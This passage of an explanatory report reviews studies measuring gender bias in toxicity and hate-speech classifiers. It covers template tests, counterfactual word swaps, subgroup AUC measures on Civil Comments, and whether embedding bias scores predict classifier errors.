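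### Closing the gap

Park and colleagues then tried three remedies on the sexist tweets. They replaced word2vec with a debiased version, from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. They added a copy of the training tweets with male and female words swapped. And they trained the network on the abusive tweets before the sexist ones. The results for the GRU were as follows:

| Change | AUC, tweets | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
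|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Debiased vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Gender swap | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Debiased vectors and gender swap | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Abusive tweets first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
| Abusive tweets first and gender swap | 0.862 | 0.768 | 0.141 | 0.095 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

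Debiased vectors alone lowered the GRU's FNED slightly but raised the FPED in all three architectures, most of all in the CNN, from 0.263 to 0.337. Combining them with the gender swap cut the GRU's FNED by 98% and its FPED by 89%, but lowered AUC on the tweets by 0.014. Park and colleagues call this combination the most effective.

But the AUC on the templates rose only from 0.633 to 0.667, so a randomly chosen toxic sentence still scored below a randomly chosen harmless one a third of the time. If the toxic and harmless scores follow normal curves of equal width, then at the threshold where the two error rates match, the classifier flags about 38% of the harmless sentences and misses about 38% of the toxic ones. Its error rates are almost the same for women and men.

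By that standard, the GRU with attention did better with all three remedies. Its AUC on the templates reached 0.912, with an FNED of 0.055 and an FPED of 0.030, though its AUC on the tweets fell from 0.890 to 0.855. Some of the improvement on the templates must come from the abusive tweets, because a classifier trained on them learns to recognise the ordinary insults in the templates.

The success of the gender swap is also less surprising than the percentages make it seem, because the swap equalises in training what the test measures. Suppose 60 of 100 tweets with "woman" are sexist and 10 of 100 with "man" are. After a swapped copy of each tweet is added, each word appears in 200 tweets, of which 70, or 35%, are sexist. The share falls for "woman" but rises for "man". Park and colleagues do not report separate error rates for women and men, so the drop in FPED could come partly from new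 false alarms on sentences about men.

*Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, by Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), reports an extreme case of a classifier whose error rates are equal across gender terms but which fails to detect hate speech. They filled templates with 12 female and 12 male terms to make 10,728 sentences, and tested six ways of turning text into numbers with six kinds of classifier on three collections of tweets. With word counts as input, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an FPED and an FNED of 0.000 on all three collections. Its average AUC on the same sentences was between 0.500 and 0.508, about the same as a classifier that gives every sentence the same label.

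Nascimento and colleagues conclude that features from BERT and RoBERTa usually lead to smaller gaps than word counts. But none of their 108 combinations had an AUC above 0.572 on these sentences, many of which they chose to be difficult. When classifiers detect so little, a small gap is not a good reason to prefer one over another.

### Comparing words for women with each other

In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) built a template test for classifiers that detect misogyny. They took synonyms for "woman" from a thesaurus, added the plurals, and kept the twelve or so terms that occurred at least three times in their training tweets. They then inserted these terms into templates such as "amazing ___" and "hit ___" to make 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynous.

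The misogyny classifier, trained on 4,000 tweets, had an AUC of 0.717 on ordinary test tweets and 0.634 on the templates. It was therefore worse at separating template phrases like "amazing women" and "filthy women" than at separating misogynous tweets from others.

This test has no male terms, so it cannot be used to compare the genders. Its FPED measures whether some words for women cause more false positives than others, so a classifier that flagged every sentence about women would score zero, the best possible result. The design is sensible for a misogyny detector, which does not need to flag insults to men.

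Nozza and colleagues then added harmless tweets containing the terms most skewed towards misogyny, and compared this with adding the same number of random tweets:

| Training data | AUC, tweets | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.717 | 0.634 | 17.49 | 20.64 |
| With chosen harmless tweets | 0.705 | 0.642 | 9.61 | 18.65 |
| With chosen harmless tweets, matched for length | 0.700 | 0.644 | 8.80 | 12.42 |
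| With random tweets | 0.713 | 0.640 | 11.44 | 26.28 |

The sums are again too large for a single run with twelve terms, so only their relative sizes are informative. Random tweets reduced the FPED about three-quarters as much as chosen tweets did. The main advantage of choosing the tweets was in the FNED, which fell with chosen tweets but rose with random ones. But the classifiers retrained on chosen tweets missed more misogyny overall, which Nozza and colleagues attribute to adding only harmless examples.

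### Swapping words in real comments

The same swap also works on sentences that people actually wrote. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call a classifier fair in this sense if its score hardly changes when one identity term replaces another. Their measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap, is

gap(x) = mean of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

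where f is the classifier's score. If "My wife wrote this article" scores 0.55, and the versions with "husband" and "sister" score 0.25 and 0.45, the gap is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. The measure needs neither a threshold nor labels for the swapped sentences, but like FPED it drops the sign.

Garg and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and used most of Dixon and colleagues' identity terms. The average gap was 0.140 on short non-toxic comments from another forum and 0.180 on template sentences. They do not give a figure for gender alone.

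They tried three remedies. "Blindness" replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, as in Park and colleagues' gender swap. "Logit pairing" adds a penalty during training whenever a comment and its swapped version get different scores:

| | Original | Blindness | Augmentation | Logit pairing, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
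| Score, "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Score, "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Average gap, terms used in training | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Average gap, terms held back | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.076 |

Blindness gives a gap of zero by flagging both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". FPED alone cannot reveal this risk. Augmentation did much less here than in Park and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because two genders are easier to balance than 35 terms. None of the remedies helped much with terms not covered in training, so a classifier treated for "woman" and "man" may still react to a word missing from the list.

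### What templates get wrong

Templates tend to be short and stilted. The sexist tweets in Park and colleagues' data average nearly 16 words, while "You are a good woman" has five, and filling "I am (identity term)" with "woman" gives "I am woman". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* uses a pair of prompts from another benchmark, which begin "If you're a/an female" and "If you're a/an male". Perspective gave the female version a toxicity score of 0.324 and the male version 0.285. Commenters don't write "a/an female", however, and the classifier may respond differently to normal English.

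Small changes in wording can also change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments and tested it with five of Jigsaw's Perspective templates. They reworded the templates in 43 ways that kept the meaning, such as changing "is a" to "can be described as a". On average, the rewording cut the FPED by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and raised the FNED by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77.

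Those sums cover many identity groups. For gender alone, Seshadri and colleagues reworded seven templates from a test of sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. Of the 40 new versions, 13 led to a different conclusion. In nine, a significant difference between men and women disappeared, in three, one appeared, and in the last, the other gender scored higher. Most versions still agreed with the original, so the test has some value, but a result from one or two templates could easily be an accident of wording.

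A more basic problem is that a swap can change whether a sentence is toxic. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is an insult but "That's so straight" is not. For gender, "You throw like a girl" is a put-down, while "You throw like a boy" is merely odd. Training a classifier to score such pairs equally makes it miss abuse. When Garg and colleagues compared their most strongly equalised classifier with the original, they found 83 toxic comments with identity terms that only the original caught, and 20 that only the new one caught. The identity term contributed to the toxicity in 27 of the 83 comments and in none of the 20.

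They suggest measuring the gap mainly on non-toxic comments, where a swap is less likely to create or remove an insult. This suits a study of false alarms, but it does not measure whether a classifier misses more abuse aimed at one gender.

### Better swaps

Later audits have dealt with some of these problems by designing the swaps more carefully. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) changes all the identity words in a text together, which matters for gender because "My wife says she is tired" needs at least two changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests for gender bias when language models assess emergency patients, leaves out cases such as pregnancy, where a swap would make no sense. It also changes the patient's gender and name separately to see which matters. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, it measures that variation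 too.

The obvious way to answer the objection about wording is to reword the test and run it again. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), an audit of geographic bias, tested four variants and found that neither of the two models it rechecked had less bias under the original wording. The variants did affect how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. In one setting, refusals to rate places for intelligence rose from 10% to 61% when the scale was reversed.

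A language model can also write the alternative version itself. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, gave Google's LaMDA real comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". They compared its versions of 200 comments with three other methods, and counted a version as good if it was fluent, no longer mentioned the group, deserved the same label and kept roughly the same meaning:

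| Method | Good versions | Average change in Perspective score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the identity words | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Replacing them from a list | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice, an earlier text generator | 10.5% | too few to measure |
| LaMDA | 62.3% | −0.15 |

The simple word list produced the most usable sentences. Fryer and colleagues argue that it also hides some of the bias, because after "Muslim" is replaced with "Christian" the comment is still about religion, and Perspective may score any mention of religion higher. LaMDA could instead replace the subject with something neutral. The methods' score changes are not strictly comparable, because each average covers only the comments that the method handled well.

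Generated versions also give researchers less control than templates do. In the paper's opening example, LaMDA turned a comment about headscarves and a "Muslim woman" into one about yarmulkes and a "Jewish man". This changed both gender and religion, so a difference in score could come from either. Fryer and colleagues did not compare women with men. A word list may work better for that comparison than for the groups they tested, because people say "man" and "husband" about as naturally as "woman" and "wife", whereas hardly anyone writes "cisgender athletes" except when discussing transgender ones.

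### Missed hatred of women

*HateCheck* (2020) contains more varied templates than the early tests, including threats, misspellings and quotations of hate speech. It fills them with terms for seven groups, including women. Two BERT classifiers labelled only 34.9% and 52.3% of the 421 sentences about women correctly, while Perspective labelled 80.5% correctly. The weaker BERT model made about twice as many errors on women as on the other groups. Since 325 of the 421 sentences are hateful, most of its errors must have been hateful sentences it labelled as non-hateful.

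The same weakness persists in some recent language models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran the *HateCheck* sentences through four models in September 2026 and measured each group's excess error. For each template, this is the group's error (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right) minus the average error for the other six groups. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women and about one other group, the excess for women is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Unlike FNED, the average excess over all templates can be negative, which means the model makes fewer errors for that group than for the others.

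Three models missed hateful sentences about women more often than those about other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Hy4 Preview missed the version about women in 30 of the 325 hateful templates (9.2%), which implies that it missed only about 1% for the other groups. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful sentences about women. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95, so the usual check would not have revealed these gaps.

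The models also explained their answers. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In 22 of its 30 misses, it described the sentence as personal or as not attacking a group, but cited group membership when the same template named another group. Adding *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce the excess.

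Some of these judgments are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the trait, so a threat against each may not mean the same thing. This reasoning doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

These results seem to contradict Park and colleagues, whose classifiers flagged sentences about women too readily. But *HateCheck* has no sentences about men, so Wang and Song compare women with other groups that often face abuse. A model could flag sentences about women more readily than those about men but less readily than those about Muslims. The models were also trained differently. Park and colleagues' biased classifiers were trained on tweets in which words for women were a sign of sexism, while general language models did not learn the task from that collection alone.

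Wang and Song found that most differences in false positives between groups disappeared when every group was tested with the same sentences. Identity words can still cause false positives. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a test on text written by language models, Perspective correctly flagged 87 samples about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, including ones like "Gay people are awesome".

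### What the classifier relied on

A swap test shows that a word changes the score, but not how the classifier combines it with the rest of the sentence. Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributes to the score. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and measures the change. If "You are a good woman" scores 0.80 and "You are a good" scores 0.25, the method attributes 0.55 of the score to "woman", although some of the change may come from leaving the sentence incomplete.

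Such results apply to one sentence at a time and are hard to generalise to a systematic bias. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) could name only a few language studies that had used explanation methods to look for bias.

Garg and colleagues also compared their classifiers' vectors for different identity terms. The average cosine similarity was 0.25 in the original classifier and 0.87 after the strongest logit pairing, so the second network represented the terms as near-synonyms. In that network, an identity term on its own had an average toxicity score of 0.12, while the placeholder that replaced identity terms in the "blind" classifier scored 0.54. The blind classifier could not distinguish between the identity terms, but a mention of any group still raised its toxicity score.

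Nejadgholi and colleagues asked a broader question: does a classifier use the sentiment of a sentence in the same way for every group? They tested a version of Detoxify that its developers had trained on Civil Comments to reduce identity bias. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), represents an idea as a direction inside the network. To get the direction for "negative statements about women", they averaged the network's internal vectors for sentences such as "Women are terrible". They then calculated whether moving a random tweet's vector slightly in that direction would raise its toxicity score:

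TCAV score = tweets whose score would rise / all tweets

They used 1,000 random tweets and repeated the calculation with 100 versions of each direction. With "They are" in place of a group, the average toxicity score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for neutral and positive ones, which is the pattern an accurate classifier should produce.

For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even positive adjectives raised the toxicity score, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would make the classifier more likely to call it toxic. Women were the only group for which the toxicity and insult scores consistently followed the sensible pattern, but neutral statements about women also raised the "identity attack" score.

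This fits the training data, since comments that mention women in Civil Comments are only moderately more toxic than average. However, a TCAV score counts the tweets whose toxicity score would rise, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. Nejadgholi and colleagues also used a single sentence pattern and did not test "men", so their result for women does not rule out a gap between the two genders.

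## Error rates on real comments about women and men

Template sentences can show that a classifier reacts to the word "woman", but not how often it misclassifies real comments about women. Measuring that error rate requires real comments labelled for both toxicity and the groups they mention, such as those in Civil Comments. These were posted on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).

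Raters tagged the groups by answering questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" They also tagged mentions that a search for identity terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Most studies count a comment as mentioning a group if about half of its raters said so. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which tested DeepMind's model Gopher on this data, accepted any share of raters above zero, so a single rater could be enough.

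### Comparing a group with the background

Borkan and colleagues proposed three versions of AUC. All three compare toxic with non-toxic comments, but they draw them from different sets of comments. The "background" set is all the comments that do not mention the group.

| Measure | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | The classifier separates toxic from harmless poorly within the group |
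| BPSN AUC | mention the group | background | Harmless comments about the group score too high, a source of false positives |
| BNSP AUC | background | mention the group | Toxic comments that mention the group score too low, a source of false negatives |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. BNSP is the reverse. Take eight comments with invented scores:

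| | Not toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention women | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Background | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 |

BPSN AUC compares the harmless comments about women (scored 0.4 and 0.6) with the toxic background comments (scored 0.5 and 0.7). The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs (all but 0.5 and 0.6), so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1.

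Any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment scored 0.5 also flags the harmless comment scored 0.6. The perfect subgroup AUC does not reflect this problem. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests that includes a version of Civil Comments, avoids subgroup AUC because the measure assumes that a site can set a separate threshold for each group.

The names BPSN and BNSP are easy to mix up. *Scaling Language Models* describes a high BPSN and a low BNSP as a tendency to mark text about a group as toxic, but under Borkan and colleagues' definitions they mean the opposite.

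The other two measures, the average equality gaps, compare harmless comments with harmless ones and toxic with toxic:

negative gap = 1/2 − P(a harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless comment about the group)

The positive gap is the same calculation for toxic comments. Both gaps run from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero is ideal. A gap above zero means comments about the group tend to score higher. In the example, both gaps are 0.5.

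These gaps are useful because they can detect shifts in score too small to rank any harmless comment above a toxic one, but they can also be large when the shift hardly matters in practice. If every harmless comment about women scored 0.11 and every other harmless comment scored 0.10, the negative gap would be 0.5, the maximum, though hardly any site would treat the comments differently. Borkan and colleagues therefore treat a gap as a possible problem and a low AUC as a likely one.

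A classifier with a higher BPSN AUC for women than another may just be more accurate overall. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) found that subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC ranked its classifiers in the same order as overall AUC, while the negative gap did not. Comparing BPSN AUCs between groups within one classifier is therefore safer than comparing them between classifiers.

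### The trouble with pinned AUC

These measures replaced an earlier one, pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had introduced with their template test. They calculate it for "gay" by combining the texts that contain the word with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset, then computing a single AUC on the mixture. This method works on the templates, where every term has the same share of toxic sentences.

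The toxic share of real comments varies by group, and pinned AUC varies with it. Suppose a classifier's BPSN AUC for a group is 0.75 and it ranks every other kind of pair perfectly, as in the example. If 8% of the background comments and 8% of the comments about the group are toxic, the pinned AUC is about 0.94. If 28% of the comments about the group are toxic, roughly the share for gay people in Civil Comments, it rises to 0.98. The classifier is just as likely to overrate a harmless comment about the group, but a smaller share of the pairs in the mixture are of the kind it misranks.

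Pinned AUC therefore overstates a classifier's performance most on the groups that receive the most abuse. Its inventors warned in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that the metric can obscure bias unless researchers carefully control the shares of toxic and harmless text. Borkan and colleagues add that one type of bias can mask another when both are combined in a single number.

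### Women and men beside other groups

*WILDS* has a test set of 133,782 comments. Its developers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times and published the average accuracy for eight groups. Subtracting from 100% gives the error rates, and their counts of comments give the toxic shares:

| Group mentioned | Share toxic | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
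| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |
| Women | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Men | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |

Training in this experiment balanced the losses on toxic and harmless comments, which catches more abuse but also raises more false alarms, so comparisons between groups are more informative than the error rates themselves. The classifier flagged harmless comments about Black people nearly three times as often as harmless comments about women. The rate for harmless comments about women was 1.6 percentage points lower than for those about men.

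The false positive rate rises almost in a straight line with the share of toxic comments, with a correlation of 0.99 across the eight groups. A classifier would produce this pattern if it had learned how often comments about each group are toxic and raised its scores to match. But groups that attract more abuse may also attract more borderline comments, which raters narrowly judged harmless and which are hard for any classifier to label. *WILDS* acknowledges that some groups may simply be harder to classify.

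A newer experiment gives a similar ranking. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, also fine-tuned DistilBERT and tested it on 20,000 comments, where its overall AUC was 0.940:

| Group mentioned | Comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 474 | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.951 |
| Women | 566 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
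| Men | 506 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.964 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.885 | 0.850 | too few |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.868 | 0.823 | too few |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.848 | 0.801 | too few |
| White | 276 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| Black | 146 | 0.756 | 0.764 | too few |

A harmless comment about women scores above a toxic background comment 12% of the time, compared with 13.5% for men, 20% for gay people and 24% for Black people. The BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) AUCs are all high, so toxic comments that mention women rarely score below harmless background comments.

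Other classifiers show the same pattern. Duchêne and colleagues compared 16 models and found the lowest subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC for comments about Black, gay, Muslim and white people. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective and found the strongest bias towards toxicity for groups such as Black, gay and Jewish people, and the weakest for men, Christians and Asian people. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) used a much simpler classifier, based on counts of words and word pairs, which did worst on harmless comments about Black people, flagging 56% of them.

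Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) seem to disagree. In *Your fairness may vary*, they measured how much the false positive rate and the share of toxic comments caught differed between comments that mention a group and comments that don't, and took the larger of the two gaps. For BERT, that gap was 0.12 for women and 0.13 for men, about the same as for white people (0.12) and Black people (0.13), but smaller than for LGBT people (0.15) and Muslims (0.20). They conclude that the problem is discussion of gender in general, more than either gender in particular.

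Reporting only the larger gap doesn't show which kind of error it reflects. BERT with ordinary training flags few harmless comments, so the larger gap is probably often in the share of toxic comments it catches, and it could mean that BERT catches either more or fewer of them. Gender may therefore have only a small effect on false alarms, even with this result.

All these results differ from the bias against women that Park and colleagues found in classifiers trained on sexist tweets. In Civil Comments, comments that mention men are slightly more often toxic than comments that mention women, and the classifiers also wrongly flag non-toxic comments that mention men slightly more often.

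Many recent papers use Borkan and colleagues' measures but report them in ways that don't allow such comparisons. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) reports one generalised mean over all the groups for each measure, so a gain for women could offset a loss for another group. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) reports the absolute difference between two groups' AUCs, so readers can't tell which group fares worse.

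### GloVe and fastText classifiers

Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, tested whether the choice of static embedding matters on this data. They trained CNNs and LSTMs, which read a comment word by word, with either GloVe or fastText vectors. The largest networks had these subgroup AUCs:

| Group mentioned | LSTM, GloVe | LSTM, fastText | CNN, GloVe | CNN, fastText |
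|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.961 |
| Women | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.944 |
| Men | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.938 |
| Muslim | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| White | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.880 | 0.881 |
| Black | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.863 |

Switching from GloVe to fastText changes the figure for women by about 0.002 at most, while the difference between women and gay people is about 0.08 with either embedding. FastText showed less bias than GloVe for eight of nine groups in the LSTM but only five in the CNN, so Kumar and Kumar's statement that it leads to less bias in eight groups is true only of the LSTM. Without repeated training runs, these small differences are weak evidence that either embedding is less biased.

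The absolute scores are also uncertain. The LSTM with fastText averages 0.917 over the nine groups here, but the paper elsewhere gives an average subgroup AUC of 0.883 for what seems to be the same network. The order of the groups still matches the other studies fairly well.

Letting training adjust the word vectors made more difference than which vectors were used. In the experiments by Duchêne and colleagues, the BPSN AUC of a convolutional network, pooled over all groups, was 0.788 with fixed GloVe vectors and 0.849 with adjustable ones. Adjustment may let the network separate an identity term from insults that lie near it in the embedding. But overall AUC also rose, from 0.953 to 0.966, so some of the gain in BPSN AUC is probably due to better accuracy in general.

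### Different shares of toxic comments

A classifier can have a higher error rate on comments about one group because more of them are toxic, even if it treats every group alike. For example, a classifier that misses 40% of toxic comments and flags 2% of harmless ones, regardless of whom they mention, would have an error rate of 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 2%, or 5.0%, where 8% of comments are toxic. Where 13.7% are toxic, as for comments that mention women, its error rate would be 7.2%.

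Surana reports this kind of figure. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rate was 3.6 percentage points above the background for comments that mention women, 5.1 points for men and 19.9 points for white people. In the imaginary case, a gap of 2.2 points appears without any bias, so more than half of the gap for women could come from the share of toxic comments alone. Even a group with only toxic comments would have an error rate of 40%, so the larger gap for white people needs more explanation. Reporting false positive and false negative rates separately, as *WILDS* does, avoids this problem.

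The background also varies between studies. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) reports that about 11% of the 450,000 comments tagged for identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. Borkan and colleagues chose some of the tagged comments because they were likely to mention identities. A study that uses only tagged comments therefore compares comments about women with a background that contains more toxic comments and more mentions of other groups.

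### Small groups and unstable results

The test set for Jigsaw's competition on this data had 5,155 comments that mention women and 4,386 that mention men, but only 1,065 that mention gay or lesbian people and 835 that mention Jewish people, according to *MAFIA* (2024). Many studies use smaller samples. In Surana's test set, the difference of 1.5 points between the error gaps for women and men amounts to about eight comments, which could easily be due to chance.

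Small samples cause a less obvious problem for calibration, which is how well scores match the actual share of toxic comments. Surana sorts comments into 15 ranges by score and averages the mismatches. The error is 0.010 for the background and higher for every group. The increase is 0.029 for women, 0.033 for men and 0.134 for Jewish people. Surana calls this a hidden fairness violation.

But the measure rises automatically as samples shrink. A range with six comments and an average score of 0.5 should contain three toxic ones. If it contains four by chance, the mismatch is 0.17, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Such chance mismatches nearly cancel out across the 18,217 background comments, but less so across the 566 comments about women. The estimate for women, 0.029, is almost at the bottom of its 95% interval (0.026 to 0.060), as one would expect if resampling added more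 noise of this kind. Much of the gap for women may therefore come from the small sample.

Randomness in training also affects measured fairness. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned the same models with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the last layers. On Civil Comments, their fairness gap varied by up to 0.05, five times the difference they found between women and men, while accuracy barely changed.

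### One ranking, many thresholds

A site that hides comments has to choose a threshold, and a better ranking does not guarantee fewer errors at that threshold. Surana retrained the classifier with more weight on small groups. For women, BPSN AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.940, but BNSP AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.852, and the error gap at a threshold of 0.5 grew slightly, from 3.6 to 4.1 points.

A site can also pass uncertain comments to human moderators. Setting aside the 20% of comments on which Surana's original classifier was least confident reduced the error gap on the rest to 1.1 points for women and eliminated it for men, but left a gap of 13.5 points for white people. Most of the extra errors on comments about women and men were apparently low-confidence predictions, while many of those on comments about white people were made with high confidence.

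### A mention is not a target

The tags record whom a comment mentions, but researchers sometimes infer more from them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* calls the people mentioned "the recipients of toxicity". Data Council conference slides on the Jigsaw work define the groups as the identities mentioned in the text, and explicitly exclude those of the author or recipient. A false negative rate of 26% for comments that mention women therefore does not mean that the classifier misses 26% of abuse aimed at women.

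Comments about women and comments about men also overlap. Baldini and colleagues found that 40% of the comments that mention men in their test set also mention women. If two groups share 40% of their comments, a difference of five percentage points between the comments that mention only one gender shrinks to three in the published rates. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* avoids this problem by dropping comments that mention both, but this removes most arguments about relations between men and women.

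*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) labels both the toxicity and the target of each text. Combining such labels with false negative rates would come closer to measuring the abuse that classifiers miss. Some of the toxic text they miss sounds friendly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) searched Civil Comments for clusters of similar mistakes and found toxic comments that a classifier had labelled non-toxic. Most of these comments were positive in tone towards minority groups defined by gender, race or religion.

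### Transgender and non-binary people

Raters could also tag a comment "transgender" or "other gender", but Borkan and colleagues count only 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, compared with 53,429 that mention women. A test set with a tenth of the comments that mention transgender people would contain about 197 harmless ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of those as toxic, the margin of error would be nearly six percentage points either way, more than three times the difference between women and men in *WILDS*.

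Most studies therefore leave these groups out or merge them. *WILDS* combines "transgender" and "other gender" with the tags for sexual orientation, so its false positive rate of 24.0% for LGBTQ people may be a poor estimate of the rate for transgender people alone. Duchêne and colleagues evaluate only groups with more than 500 test comments.

Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, tried to make up for the shortage by rewriting tweets in gender-neutral language before training. On template sentences, the bias for gender-neutral wording was closer to the bias for men than to the bias for women. However, their method turns "she is an actress" into "they are an actor", which removes a reference to a woman from the training data without adding any examples of how people write about someone who is non-binary.

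## Whether embedding scores predict classifier errors

If an embedding's WEAT score predicted the errors of classifiers built on it, developers could skip the slow work of comparing errors on labelled comments about women and men.

Many researchers have worked as if embedding scores predict classifier errors. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, counts 34 papers at major conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. The team knew of no study confirming that a less biased embedding leads to a less biased application. Park and colleagues had found that debiased word2vec increased the false positive gap in all three of their networks, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show whether embedding bias and classifier bias generally rise and fall together.

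### Making embeddings more and less biased

To test whether embedding scores predict classifier errors, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many embeddings that differed in bias and little else. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors on 3.6 million English tweets from 2019, then altered them to increase or decrease their bias.

One method deletes some sentences from the text before training, either ones that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce bias, or ones that go against a stereotype, such as "She was a talented analyst", to increase it. The team never removed more than 5% of the text. The other method, Attract-Repel, adjusts the vectors after training. It moves "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper" to reduce bias, or does the reverse to increase it.

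They avoided the usual method of subtracting a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had found that it leaves a word's neighbours mostly unchanged. Subtraction could therefore lower the WEAT score without changing anything that affects a classifier.

For each embedding, the team recorded three WEAT scores and trained a hate speech detector, a convolutional network that held the word vectors fixed, on the tweets from Founta and colleagues. They then labelled about 10,000 test tweets by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither. Civil Comments does not record the target of a comment. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, later used the same test set but give its size as 15,000 tweets, with 1,837 aimed at men and 1,594 at women.

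The two error measures were the gaps in recall and precision, each calculated as men minus women. The appendix to the original paper defines the second measure as a difference in false positive rates, but the experiments used precision. Precision also depends on the share of tweets that are hateful, so it can differ between groups even when recall and the false positive rate are the same for both. For example, if 500 of 1,000 tweets aimed at men are hateful and 400 of 1,000 aimed at women are, a detector that catches 90% of the hateful tweets and flags 10% of the harmless ones in each group has a precision of 90% (450/500) for men and 86% (360/420) for women.

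### The English results

In the English hate speech charts, neither gap tended to increase with the WEAT score. Both would have if WEAT predicted errors.

The recall results combined two opposite trends. Higher WEAT scores went with larger recall gaps among embeddings that the team altered with Attract-Repel, but with smaller gaps among embeddings trained on edited text. Both correlations were moderate, and they cancelled out when the team pooled all the embeddings. A developer who knows only an embedding's WEAT score therefore can't tell which trend applies. Neither method showed a correlation for precision.

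Results also differed between the unaltered embeddings. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women, so a larger share of the flagged tweets aimed at women were false alarms. With word2vec, precision was 4 points lower for men. The detectors were tested on the same tweets, so a difference between the genders in how many tweets were hateful can't explain why the gap reversed.

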